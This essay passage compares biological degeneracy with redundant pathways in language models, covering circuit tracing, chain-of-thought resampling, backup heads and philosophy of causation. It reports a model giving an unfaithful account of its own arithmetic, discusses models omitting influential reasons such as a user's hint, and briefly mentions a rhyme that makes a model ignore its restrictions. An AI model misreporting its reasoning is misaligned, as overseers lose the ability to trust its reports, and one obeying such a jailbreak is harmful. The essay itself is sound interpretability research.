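Reading aloud is a good task for studying alternative pathways because two groups of patients have opposite difficulties. People with surface dyslexia struggle with irregular words such as "choir" but can sound out an invented word such as "choop". People with phonological dyslexia have the reverse problem. Both groups read regular words such as "chop" fairly well, which suggests that a reader can either sound out a regular word or recognise it as a whole.

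Seghier, Lee and colleagues (2008), in *Inter-subject variability in the use of two different neuronal networks*, looked for this difference among healthy readers. They scanned 43 people who read short, familiar, regular words aloud with 99 per cent accuracy. Since everyone did the same task with similar words, they treated differences in activity as differences between readers. They chose two places in the left occipito-temporal cortex, on the underside of the brain. For each place, they looked for other areas that were more active in readers who showed more activity there.

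People with high activity at the forward site also tended to have high activity in the putamen and in frontal areas associated with meaning. High activity at the rear site went with high activity in parietal areas on both sides, which are associated with visual attention. The two networks weren't strict alternatives, since activity at the two sites was nearly unrelated (r = 0.15) and some people had high activity at both or low activity at both. All but one of the readers activated the rear site, while only 65 per cent activated the forward one. Seghier and colleagues suggest that the rear site may supply both networks.

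They also timed 15 of the readers on 50 irregular and 20 invented words outside the scanner. They expected people who were relatively fast with irregular words to have more activity in the forward network, which is linked to meaning. They found the opposite, and suggested that higher activity may reflect greater effort rather than efficiency. This explanation is tentative because only 15 people were timed. If it is right, anyone who used the scans alone to judge which kind of reading each person found easier would have picked the wrong one.

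Other studies confirm that equally good readers differ. In *Individual Differences in the Neural and Cognitive Mechanisms of Single Word Reading*, Fischer-Baum, Kook and colleagues (2018) sorted readers by their brain responses and found groups that differed in how they used letter-to-sound rules but not in reading skill. *The Misguided Veneration of Averageness in Clinical Neuroscience* cites work by Kherif and colleagues that found four patterns of activity among people with equivalent scores. *Interpreting and Utilising Intersubject Variability in Brain Function* connects a person's strategy with teaching and practice, since some schools teach children to sound words out and others teach them to recognise whole words.

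Group averages hide such differences. Noppeney, Penny and colleagues (2006), in *Identification of degenerate neuronal systems based on intersubject variability*, observe that group studies usually assume one common system and treat variation between people as noise. If people use different systems, their results should form several clusters. But *Context-sensitive computational mechanistic explanation in cognitive neuroscience* cites evidence that even a single person can have several neural substrates for reading braille, so knowing which system someone usually relies on may not tell us how they read a particular word.

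### Several heads write the same word

Language models are easier to study in this respect because researchers can't return a patient's brain to its state before a stroke, but they can rerun a model on exactly the same prompt with A, B or both removed, although self-repair complicates the results.

Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *How to think step-by-step*, tried to avoid this problem by looking for parallel pathways without switching any of them off. They studied Llama-2 7B, an early open model, and put worked examples in its prompt to make it write a chain of thought. In a typical question, they told the model that tumpuses are bright, lempuses are tumpuses and Max is a lempus, then asked whether Max is bright. Because the words were invented, the model could not rely on facts it had memorised.

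The researchers divided each chain of thought into ten subtasks. In some the model decided which fact to use next, in some it copied a fact, and in others it drew an inference from two facts. The sets of attention heads used for different kinds of subtask overlapped considerably, although the researchers had expected a separate circuit for each kind. Within a subtask, several heads, all in the second half of the model, wrote the correct next word at the same time. These heads took the word from different places: the worked examples, the question, or the chain of thought written so far.

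This is stronger evidence than a brain scan, because a head that writes a word directly raises that word's logit. But it doesn't show whether any one pathway would have been enough alone. To find out, the researchers would have to remove the pathways separately and together, which is what they were trying to avoid.

The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) and *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) state the finding more strongly. Both describe the model as solving the problem through shortcuts while also following the steps, with the two approaches converging in later layers. However, Dutta and colleagues traced the next word of each subtask, not only the final answer. When the subtask is to copy "Max is a lempus", the question is the right place to find "lempus", so a head that reads it there isn't necessarily taking a shortcut to the conclusion that Max is bright.

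### Thirty-six plus fifty-nine

Parallel pathways can also be parts of one method. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They built a substitute model with parts that are easier to interpret, then mapped which parts influenced which on this one prompt. One pathway estimated the sum, while another used the 6 and the 9 to find its last digit exactly. Later features combined the two results to give 95.

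If the estimate narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, ten possibilities remain, and the model needs the last digit, 5, to pick out 95. The last digit isn't enough on its own, because 5, 15, 25 and so on all end in 5. The pathways run in parallel, but neither can replace the other, so this case belongs in the row of the table of systems A and B where the task needs both.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. This is partly right, because the model did use the 6 and the 9 to find the last digit, but the traced pathways didn't carry a 1. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, and separately learned to do it. A model can therefore give a mathematically correct explanation that describes a calculation it didn't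 perform.

The substitute only approximates the model, so the map could be missing a pathway, including one the answer depends on. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* accepts that this kind of tracing can distinguish a faithful account from a rationalisation, but notes that it takes a lot of work and covers only individual examples. We only need to cover one example to explain one answer, but the amount of work is a more serious problem, particularly when the answer follows thousands of words of reasoning.

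### Resampling a chain of thought

The model gave its answer before describing how it had added the numbers, so the description couldn't have affected the answer. A chain of thought can affect the answer because the model processes those tokens while producing it. *Opening the Black Box* says that the extra tokens let a model carry out algorithms that don't fit into a single forward pass. The survey also mentions models that solved complex problems after writing only dots, so extra tokens can help even when their content has nothing to do with the problem.

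In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured the influence of individual sentences in chains of thought from R1-Distill Qwen-14B, a small model trained to reason at length before answering. They chose ten difficult mathematics problems that the model solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect chain for each. The 20 chains averaged 144 sentences.

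For each sentence S, they let the model continue 100 times from just before S and 100 times from just after it, then compared the final answers. From the first set they kept only continuations that began with a sentence sufficiently different in meaning from S. The importance of S is

importance(S) = D[p(answer | S replaced) ‖ p(answer | S kept)],

where D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P log(P/Q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when the two distributions of answers are the same and grows as they move apart. Resampling every sentence of the 20 chains would take nearly 290,000 continuations.

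By this measure, sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt mattered more than those that did calculations. But when the researchers interrupted the model after each sentence and made it answer immediately, calculations shifted the answer most. The two tests measure different things. If a plan makes a calculation almost inevitable, replacing the plan can change the outcome, while replacing the calculation has little effect because the model will do it anyway. The calculation may still supply the number in the answer.

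Bogdan and colleagues also blocked attention to one sentence at a time and measured how much the probabilities of words in later sentences changed. This should isolate a sentence's direct influence. The results correlated positively with those from resampling in 19 of the 20 chains, with an average rank correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. The researchers consider this agreement substantial because the methods measure partly different things, but it is too weak for either method to replace the other.

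The choice of problems affects the scores too. If a model always solves a problem, whatever happens to any single sentence, then every sentence has an importance of zero, even if the model needs to write something to solve it. Choosing problems with uncertain outcomes avoids this, but the results may then not hold for easier questions that models answer reliably.

### When a deleted step comes back

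*Thought Branches* (2025) addresses another limitation of this measure. After researchers replace a sentence, the model may write the same idea later in the continuation. The paper defines a sentence's resilience as the number of times researchers must intervene to stop its content from reappearing. It also proposes a stricter measure of importance, one that compares the original answers with those from continuations in which the content never appears.

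Suppose a model is right 90 per cent of the time if a certain idea appears anywhere in its reasoning and 50 per cent of the time if it doesn't. If researchers delete the idea once and it returns in 80 per cent of the continuations, the model will be right in

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82

of them. Deleting the sentence lowers accuracy by only 8 percentage points, whereas keeping the idea out altogether lowers it by 40. If we count answers only as right or wrong, the divergence is 0.04 bits in the first case and 0.74 bits in the second. One deletion would therefore make an important idea look almost irrelevant.

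The stricter measure can instead overstate the idea's importance. If nearly every sensible solution mentions the idea, the continuations that never mention it will be unrepresentative. In some of them, the model may have misunderstood the problem or given up early, which would partly explain its lower accuracy. Researchers could compare these continuations with ones that exclude an equally common but irrelevant idea.

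A step may also have an alternative that looks nothing like it. Bogdan and colleagues gave their model the problem of finding how many binary digits are needed to write the base-16 number 66666. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 20, the answer the model initially pursued. But the leading 6 is 0110 in binary, and the initial zero doesn't count, so the answer is 19. Converting the number to decimal gives 419,430, which lies between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹ and so also needs 19 binary digits. If researchers deleted the remark about the leading zero and the model converted the number to decimal instead, the answer wouldn't change, but the remark could still have produced the answer in the original run.

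The table lists several reasons why the answer may not change after one step is deleted, and how researchers could tell them apart.

| Role of the step in the original run | Why the answer survives | What would reveal the difference |
|---|---|---|
| It had no influence on the answer | Nothing was lost | The answer also survives when the known alternatives are blocked |
| It supplied a needed idea | The model writes the idea again | Keep the idea out of the whole continuation |
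| It completed one method | The model uses another written method | Block both methods |
| It supported the answer alongside internal computation | The internal computation is enough | Delete the step and ablate the internal pathway together |

An unchanged answer therefore doesn't show that the step was idle. Even the test for the first row isn't conclusive, because there may be an alternative the researchers don't know about.

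Effects other than the final answer can help show whether a step influenced the reasoning, as they did in the patient whose motor area was less active during successful reading. Bogdan and colleagues calculated how much each sentence changed the probability of each later sentence. If deleting a step makes the next three sentences much less likely but leaves the answer the same, the step influenced the reasoning. Whether it also influenced the answer depends on whether those three sentences did.

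Resampling also differs from ablating a component during a single forward pass. The ablation changes only that component and whatever depends on it. When a reasoning model writes a different sentence, each later sentence may differ too, so the result is no longer the original run. Resampling shows what the model tends to do from a given point, averaged over a hundred possible continuations. To learn what the model used in the original run, researchers also need to keep the original text and intervene on the computation that processes it.

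The importance of the text probably also depends on the problem. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* argues that the difficulty of a task affects the causal role of the chain of thought, which we would expect if a model can solve an easy problem in one forward pass but has to write down intermediate results for a hard one. If a model succeeds only when it writes, the text as a whole contributes to the answer, even if the model can replace any single step. This doesn't show which steps matter, or whether their words mean the same thing to the model as to a reader.

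### What a written explanation can be held to

Suppose a model has worked out in both ways that the number has 19 binary digits, and the user also wrote in the prompt that the answer is probably 19. The model then gives a short explanation that mentions only the leading zero. Whether this explanation is faithful depends on what we require of it.

We might require only that the explanation name a pathway that contributed to the answer. If the remark about the leading zero did contribute, the explanation passes. Researchers can test this standard because they need to examine only the pathway that the explanation names. The standard also rules out invented methods, such as carrying the 1 in 36 + 59 if the model didn't do so. But a model could pass by mentioning its most respectable reason and leaving out the rest. If it mentioned only the calculation, a reader wouldn't know that the note had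 also influenced the answer.

Requiring an explanation to list every contributing pathway would reveal the note and tell readers which changes to the prompt might matter. But it is hard to know where to stop, because many components of a model affect each logit slightly, and some of them oppose the answer. The length of the list depends on how finely we divide the model and how small an effect we count. No readable explanation could include every component. A more practical requirement would cover every reason in the prompt or the chain of thought whose effect exceeds a stated size. Even then, a complete list wouldn't show whether each reason was enough by itself or the reasons worked only together, as the two pathways in the addition example did.

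An explanation could instead name something that would have been sufficient for the answer. Readers often need this to check whether the answer is correct. The argument about the leading zero proves that 19 is right, however the model arrived at it. But school addition is also sufficient to get 95 from 36 and 59, and it still misdescribes what the model did. Similarly, a latent brain system could have done the task but didn't. An explanation that names only a sufficient method justifies the answer without explaining how the model produced it. A valid written argument also doesn't show that the model could have followed it without help from its other pathways.

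An explanation of how the model reached its answer should, at minimum, name only pathways that contributed. That is enough for some purposes, but if someone will use the explanation to decide whether to trust the model in a new situation, it should also mention any other reason that could have changed the answer, including one that matters only when another reason is missing or weak. Removing such a reason alone may not reveal its influence, so researchers would also have to test whether deleting the user's note changes the answer when the calculations are blocked or contain an error.

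## Where evolved organisms and trained models differ

Biologists developed their methods for organisms shaped by natural selection. A language model's circuits also form without a designer's plan, but training works differently from selection, and this affects what we should expect to find where parts overlap in function.

### Credit for a gene and credit for a weight

Edelman and Gally argued in 2001 that degeneracy is both necessary for natural selection and an inevitable result of it. It is inevitable because selection acts on whole organisms. Whether an animal reproduces doesn't show which of its thousands of genes helped, so selection can't remove overlap as an engineer would. It keeps whatever combination of genes works, even if several of them contribute to the same trait. Degeneracy is necessary because selection needs a population whose members differ genetically. If every gene were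 the only means to some vital function, most mutations would be fatal and little variation would survive.

The claim about credit is more convincing for one generation than for many. In a sexual species, each version of a gene occurs with many combinations of other genes, and it spreads if its carriers have more offspring on average. Selection therefore credits single genes, but slowly. In his note *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah points out that biologists have found it useful to treat genes as the units of selection.

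Selection does little to preserve a gene that has a substitute. Suppose either of two genes is enough for survival, and one animal in 100 lacks a working version of the second. Losing the first gene is then fatal in only 1 per cent of animals, and if the second gene never failed, losing the first would never be fatal. Mutations should gradually ruin a gene if another gene fully covers its only function. A degenerate part is less likely to be lost, because selection preserves it for its other functions.

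Gradient descent, the procedure that trains language models, assigns credit much more precisely. For each weight w it calculates ∂L/∂w, the rate at which the loss L (a measure of prediction error) would change if w changed slightly and all other weights stayed fixed. It then moves w a small step in the direction that lowers L. We might expect such exact accounting to eliminate overlap, but it need not. Suppose two components contribute a and b to an output that should equal 1, and the loss is

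L = ½(a + b − 1)².

The gradient is a + b − 1 for both a and b, so they grow at the same rate until they add up to 1. If they start at 0.01 and 0.03, they end at 0.49 and 0.51. Nothing in the procedure favours having one of them supply the whole total.

Olah suggests a less even outcome. If two circuits compute similar things and one does it better, the other may receive less and less gradient until a different circuit takes over its neurons. The example becomes less even if each contribution is the product of two equal weights, one for reading a signal and one for writing it. Each contribution then grows in proportion to its current size, so the same start leads to 0.25 and 0.75. The weaker component does less but doesn't disappear. For it to disappear, the two would probably have to compete for something scarce, such as neurons. Olah calls his note speculative, and he has low confidence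 in his related impression that many neurons detect similar things early in training before most of them move to other tasks.

The usual loss for language models also rewards raising the probability of a correct answer that is already the model's top choice. If a model chooses between two names and the right one leads by m logits, the gradient that increases m is proportional to 1/(1 + e^m). This is 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.02 at a margin of 4, but it never reaches zero. Training can therefore add a second component that contributes 2 logits when the first already produces the right answer. The model then still gives the right answer if either component is removed, although with lower probability.

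None of this explains why a dormant backup would persist. In the small model that Gong and colleagues constructed for their proof, slight changes in the backup's activity don't affect the output while the primary components work, so the gradient with respect to that activity is exactly zero. If training also shrinks weights that don't help reduce the loss, as many training procedures do, the backup should fade as a spare gene does. For it to last, the primary components must sometimes fail during training, or the backup must be useful for something else.

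Dropout would make components fail during training, but Chinchilla compensated for disabled components even though it was trained without dropout. The primary components may also fail on some texts when nobody has disabled them. Four of the eight backup name movers in GPT-2 small visibly do different work in the intact model, as we would expect from the biological argument. Researchers could test this further by ablating each backup alone on a wide range of ordinary text and looking for passages where the model performs worse.

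### Hearts, thumps and spandrels

Whether a backup "is for" replacing another part depends on what we mean by function. On an account associated with the philosopher Larry Wright, a part's function is the effect that explains why the part is there. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping sound, but selection kept them because they pump, so only pumping is their function. On an account associated with Robert Cummins, a part's function is whatever it contributes to a capacity we want to explain. If that capacity is doctors' ability to detect a faulty valve with a stethoscope, the sound has a function too.

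Knockouts and ablations measure function in Cummins's sense. *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, an essay by Sean Trott, uses this sense of function to ask when two models have the same circuit. Trott's main criterion is that knocking out the circuit changes both models' behaviour in similar ways. He would also compare when the circuits arise in training, which layers they are in, how they connect to other parts, and how their weights are configured. These extra criteria are useful when circuits have backups, because if only one model has a backup, the same circuit will appear unimportant in that model and important in the other.

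It is less clear whether a model component can have a function in Wright's sense. A model has no ancestors that reproduced because of what their attention heads did. But if a part only needs to have its present form because of its effects, a trained component qualifies, since gradient descent changed its weights in ways that reduced the loss.

We can investigate this history more directly in models than in animals, because developers can save copies of a model throughout training. Trott used saved copies of four small Pythia models, each trained nine times from different random starts, to follow heads that attend to the previous token. These heads emerged at very similar times across each model's nine runs, and somewhat earlier and faster in larger models. He measured only where the heads attend, so his results show when this behaviour developed but not why it developed. To find out why,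 researchers could calculate which texts produced the gradients that strengthened each head.

Whether the backup name movers have the function of standing in for the name movers depends on the sense of function used. They do in Cummins's sense, because they clearly contribute to the model's capacity to give the right name after damage. In Wright's sense, they do only if the name movers sometimes failed during training and those failures helped shape the backups. If training shaped the backups for other texts, their role as backups is a side effect, like the thump of the heart.

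Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin warned biologists in 1979 against assuming that every trait is an adaptation. Their best-known example was the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the tapering triangular spaces left between round arches that support a dome. Spandrels are a by-product of the arches and dome, but mosaics fill the ones in St Mark's so well that a visitor might think the architect created the spaces to hold them.

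Some self-repair may also be a spandrel. Designers include normalisation to keep training stable, but Rushing and Nanda found that it also offsets part of the effect of an ablation. The differences between circuits for rare and common words may likewise be by-products of the circuit search, in which case they are weak evidence about the model. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the extra edges worked about equally well for both kinds of word.

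A feature that began as a by-product may still have a use now, as the spandrels did once they were decorated with mosaics. Normalisation was present throughout training, so other components may have come to depend on its effects. Before dismissing a difference as a by-product, we should show what produces it and that it does not affect performance. The transfer tests on rare and common words address only performance.

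### Changing one cause at a time

An experiment that removes a part is easiest to interpret if the remaining parts keep working by the same rules. The philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account of causation includes this idea. In *Mechanistic Explanation*, Woodward (2013) says that X causes Y in given background conditions if some possible intervention on X would change Y or its probability. The intervention must affect Y only through X. In *What Is a Mechanism?*, Woodward (2002) adds that the parts of a mechanism are modular, meaning that we could in principle change how one behaves without changing the others.

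Boone, in *Robustness and Modularity*, illustrates this with a mousetrap. The positions of its catch and holding bar, X₁ and X₂, determine the hammer's starting position, Y₁. That position and the strength of the spring, Y₂, determine the force of the blow, Z:

Y₁ = aX₁ + bX₂ + U

Z = cY₁ + dY₂ + V

U and V represent causes left out of the model. If we pull the hammer back by hand, we override the first equation, but the second still holds. The trap would not be modular if moving the hammer also changed how the spring affects the force. We could then no longer tell the effects of the hammer's position from those of the spring.

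According to Boone, Sandra Mitchell argued in 2008 and 2009 that robust biological systems often fail this condition. She cites the many gene knockouts that have little or no visible effect. If a spare copy of the gene explains the result, researchers can remove that copy too. But if the organism still looks normal with every copy gone, the gene network may have reorganised so that the remaining genes interact by different rules. Mitchell concludes that such systems need new accounts of causation and that no single experimental method will suit them all.

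Edwards and Palsson's calculations in 2000 show how the bacterium *E. coli* could reorganise its metabolism when a single reaction is blocked. Of the 48 reactions they considered, only seven were essential. Blocking the enzyme G6PD shuts down the pathway that normally supplies two-thirds of the cell's NADPH, a molecule it needs to build fats and DNA. Growth stays almost normal because the cell makes much more NADPH by another route.

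Boone first replies that many silent knockouts may have effects nobody has looked for. The German Mouse Clinic examined more than 80 knockout lines and found previously unknown effects in 95 per cent of them. Mice lacking the MC5-R receptor had passed a long list of tests before researchers made them swim for an unrelated study of stress and found that their fur stayed wet unusually long, because a gland wasn't working properly. Researchers who assume modularity have a reason to keep looking for effects like this. But Boone accepts that some knockouts probably do involve real compensation.

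His main reply is that other parts can change in response to an intervention without any change in the rules. He discusses experiments by Swensen and Bean (2005) on Purkinje cells, large neurons in the cerebellum that fire in bursts. Sodium flowing into the cell helps sustain the burst, and potassium flowing out opposes it. When Swensen and Bean blocked part of the sodium current with a toxin, the cell's voltage changed, which roughly halved the potassium currents, and the burst continued. The potassium currents still affected the burst in the same way, but they were smaller.

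The cells also kept bursting in mice that lacked the gene for one type of sodium channel, but for a different reason. They had more calcium current, and their potassium channels had become less responsive to calcium. Boone counts this as modular because the knockout caused both changes. The knockout is a weaker case for modularity than the toxin, because the relation between calcium and potassium changed, and the definition he adopts requires the other equations to stay the same. We can preserve modularity by including in the model the slow process that altered the channels, or by applying the condition only over short periods. Boone acknowledges that a system may be modular on one timescale and appear not to be on another. Woodward (2021), in *Causation and Mechanisms in Biology*, also distinguishes failures of modularity from redundancy and from causal cycles.

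A language model is modular during a single forward pass, even when it repairs itself. Its weights are fixed, so an ablation overrides one component's output without changing the formula of any later component. In the model constructed by Gong and colleagues, raising the backup's activity by 0.1 adds nothing to the answer while the primary components work, but adds a tenth of the backup's full contribution once they are gone. The same formula produces both results, because it makes the backup's effect depend on whether the primary components are present.

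Mitchell's argument is therefore weaker for ablations than for knockouts. It becomes stronger if researchers train the ablated model further, because training changes the formulas.

Modularity doesn't guarantee that a cause will have a visible effect. Methods that infer causes from statistical data often assume causal faithfulness, roughly that causally connected variables will not look independent. (This is unrelated to the faithfulness of explanations.) Boone imagines that eating fish lowers the risk of dementia through omega-3 fatty acids and raises it by exactly the same amount through mercury. The data would then show no connection between fish and dementia. Such exact cancellation may be common in robust systems, though researchers usually dismiss it as too improbable to matter. But compensation often has limits. Purkinje cells kept bursting with up to about half of their sodium conductance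 gone, so a larger reduction would reveal that sodium matters.

### Does a part with a substitute belong to the mechanism?

Carl Craver proposed mutual manipulability as a test for whether a part belongs to the mechanism behind a behaviour. Changing the part must be able to change the behaviour, and vice versa. *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* describes Baumgartner and Casini's (2017) objection that the test is impossible to carry out because we can't manipulate a whole and its part independently. The note replies that scientists do such experiments all the time, and that a part also interacts causally with the other parts of the same whole.

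Redundancy causes a more practical problem. The three name movers in GPT-2 small easily pass one half of Craver's test, because changing the input sentence changes what they attend to and copy. But they nearly fail the other half, because removing them barely changes the model's preference for the right name, even though they normally write the answer.

If we repeated the test after removing the substitutes, the name movers would pass. But a completely dormant backup would also pass once the name movers were removed. The revised test therefore identifies parts that could belong to some mechanism for the behaviour, including parts that contribute nothing in the intact model. To find out which parts contribute on a given occasion, we also need to measure each part's contribution while the others are still in place.

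### The Donkey Kong transistor

Neither biologists nor interpretability researchers can usually check their explanations against a known design. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tried standard neuroscience methods on a system that engineers already understand. They simulated the MOS 6502, a processor used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an Atari games console. The simulation records the state of all 3,510 transistors. They used three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the processor's "behaviours".

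They first disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still started. Disabling any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while disabling any of another 1,565 had no effect. Some of the others stopped only one game. Each of these is part of some simple operation, such as adding two digits, that one game needs while it starts up and the others don't. A naive researcher could wrongly conclude that a transistor that stops only Donkey Kong is specialised for that game.

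Of the lesions, 1,565 (45 per cent) were silent, but few of these transistors are likely to have had a substitute, because engineers don't normally give each transistor one. Starting a game presumably uses only part of the processor. Researchers studying degeneracy can therefore find a large share of silent lesions because they tested too few behaviours.

The other methods also found real patterns that didn't explain how the chip works. The activity of a few transistors closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel drawn, though none was directly involved in setting it. Average activity in different regions had rhythms like those in brain recordings, but these were by-products of the computation. A method that infers influence from timing correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds intermediate results, but missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. Summarising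 all the activity in six components revealed signals related to the clock and to reading and writing memory.

Jonas and Kording conclude that more data won't be enough to understand the brain, and that researchers should first test their methods on artificial systems with known designs. They had no numerical score for understanding, so their conclusion that the methods failed is a judgement. They also tested only the start of each game and mostly used standard versions of the methods. They say lesions might have been more informative if the processor had been repeating a single operation. Tasks such as choosing between "Mary" and "John" come closer to this, because they limit the model to a narrow problem.

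Language model researchers can go further and build a known mechanism into a model. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) converts a human-written program into the weights of a transformer, so anyone can check whether a method for explaining models recovers the program. But such models are much tidier than trained ones, and a programmer is unlikely to include a second way of doing the same thing by accident. The small transformers that Bayat Makou and colleagues trained on two rules are more realistic, but each prompt required only one rule.

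Researchers would need to plant overlapping pathways in models to test methods for detecting degeneracy. One model could have two identical pathways, another two different pathways that are both active, and a third an active pathway with a dormant backup. Each model should still give the same answer when either pathway is removed alone. A good method would distinguish the three models and detect no overlap in a fourth that has only one pathway. The planted pathways should also perform other functions, because real backups are probably harder to recognise when they do.

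### What is easier in a model

Researchers can make exact copies of a model, ablate one component in each, and run every copy on the same prompt. Biologists can't do this even with genetically identical mice, which differ in their development and experience. Swensen and Bean, for example, had to use different animals for the knockout. When two copies' outputs differ after an ablation, the ablation caused the difference, apart from small rounding errors or random token sampling.

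A thousand copies of GPT-2 small, however, still amount to one individual, so they can't replace a population. The nine training runs that Trott compared are closer to nine animals. The largest models are so expensive to train that researchers will rarely have even two runs to compare.

Researchers can read every weight and record every activation in a trained model, which Olah considers a major advantage over neuroscience. Outsiders can't do this for most of the leading commercial models because they don't have the weights. Complete data also isn't enough to produce an explanation, since Jonas and Kording had it for the microprocessor they studied and still couldn't explain how it worked. With full access, researchers no longer have to wonder whether an unmeasured part compensated, but they still have to decide which of the measured changes matter.

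### Biological analogies and general laws

Olah thinks analogies with biology are useful because they encourage researchers to look closely at a network's internal structure. He compares genes that have several unrelated effects to neurons that respond to several unrelated things. He also compares convergent evolution, such as bats and dolphins independently developing echolocation, to the way similar features and circuits form in separately trained models.

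Olah, who describes himself as a layman in biology, recommends treating all these analogies with caution. Echolocation is an ability, whereas a feature is an internal part of a network, so a closer parallel would be two species that independently came to use the same chemical. Biologists simplify gene networks by looking for small recurring patterns of connections, called motifs. Their standard methods assume that most pairs of genes aren't connected, but in a neural network most possible connections have some weight, so the methods don't transfer directly.

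The essay *Interpretability through two lenses* argues that researchers should also look for general laws, as physicists do. A catalogue of millions of features and their combinations may be as hard to understand as the model itself. Thermodynamics, by contrast, describes a gas by a few quantities, such as pressure and temperature, without following each molecule. As early evidence that neural networks have similar regularities, the essay cites findings that many networks follow similar paths through training and that simple linear transformations can match different models' internal representations.

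This approach suits degeneracy in one respect, because a vast number of molecular arrangements give a gas the same pressure, and we can explain the pressure without knowing which arrangement the gas is in. Woodward allows for similar explanations in biology. Some effects may occur whenever a neural network has a certain overall pattern of connections, whatever the details, so the pattern makes the difference to whether they occur. He considers such explanations less mechanical than accounts of individual parts, but not inferior, and thinks the two can support each other.

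In a comment on the essay, a reader objects that general quantities are too coarse for safety. The reader argues that if a one-sentence rhyme can make a model ignore its restrictions, an average over millions of parameters won't reveal the problem. The reader also doubts that biology and physics differ so neatly, since physicists study abrupt transitions and some neuroscientists use statistical physics. The essay's author replies that the contrast is only an analogy, and that a law can guide research without being precise, citing the impossibility of perpetual motion as an example.

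That reply supports using general laws as guidance, but not as explanations of a particular answer. If a law holds for every working arrangement, we can't use it to work out which arrangement produced that answer. The shared representations that the essay cites have the same limitation, since two models could represent "Mary" in the same way and still use quite different heads to copy the name to the output.
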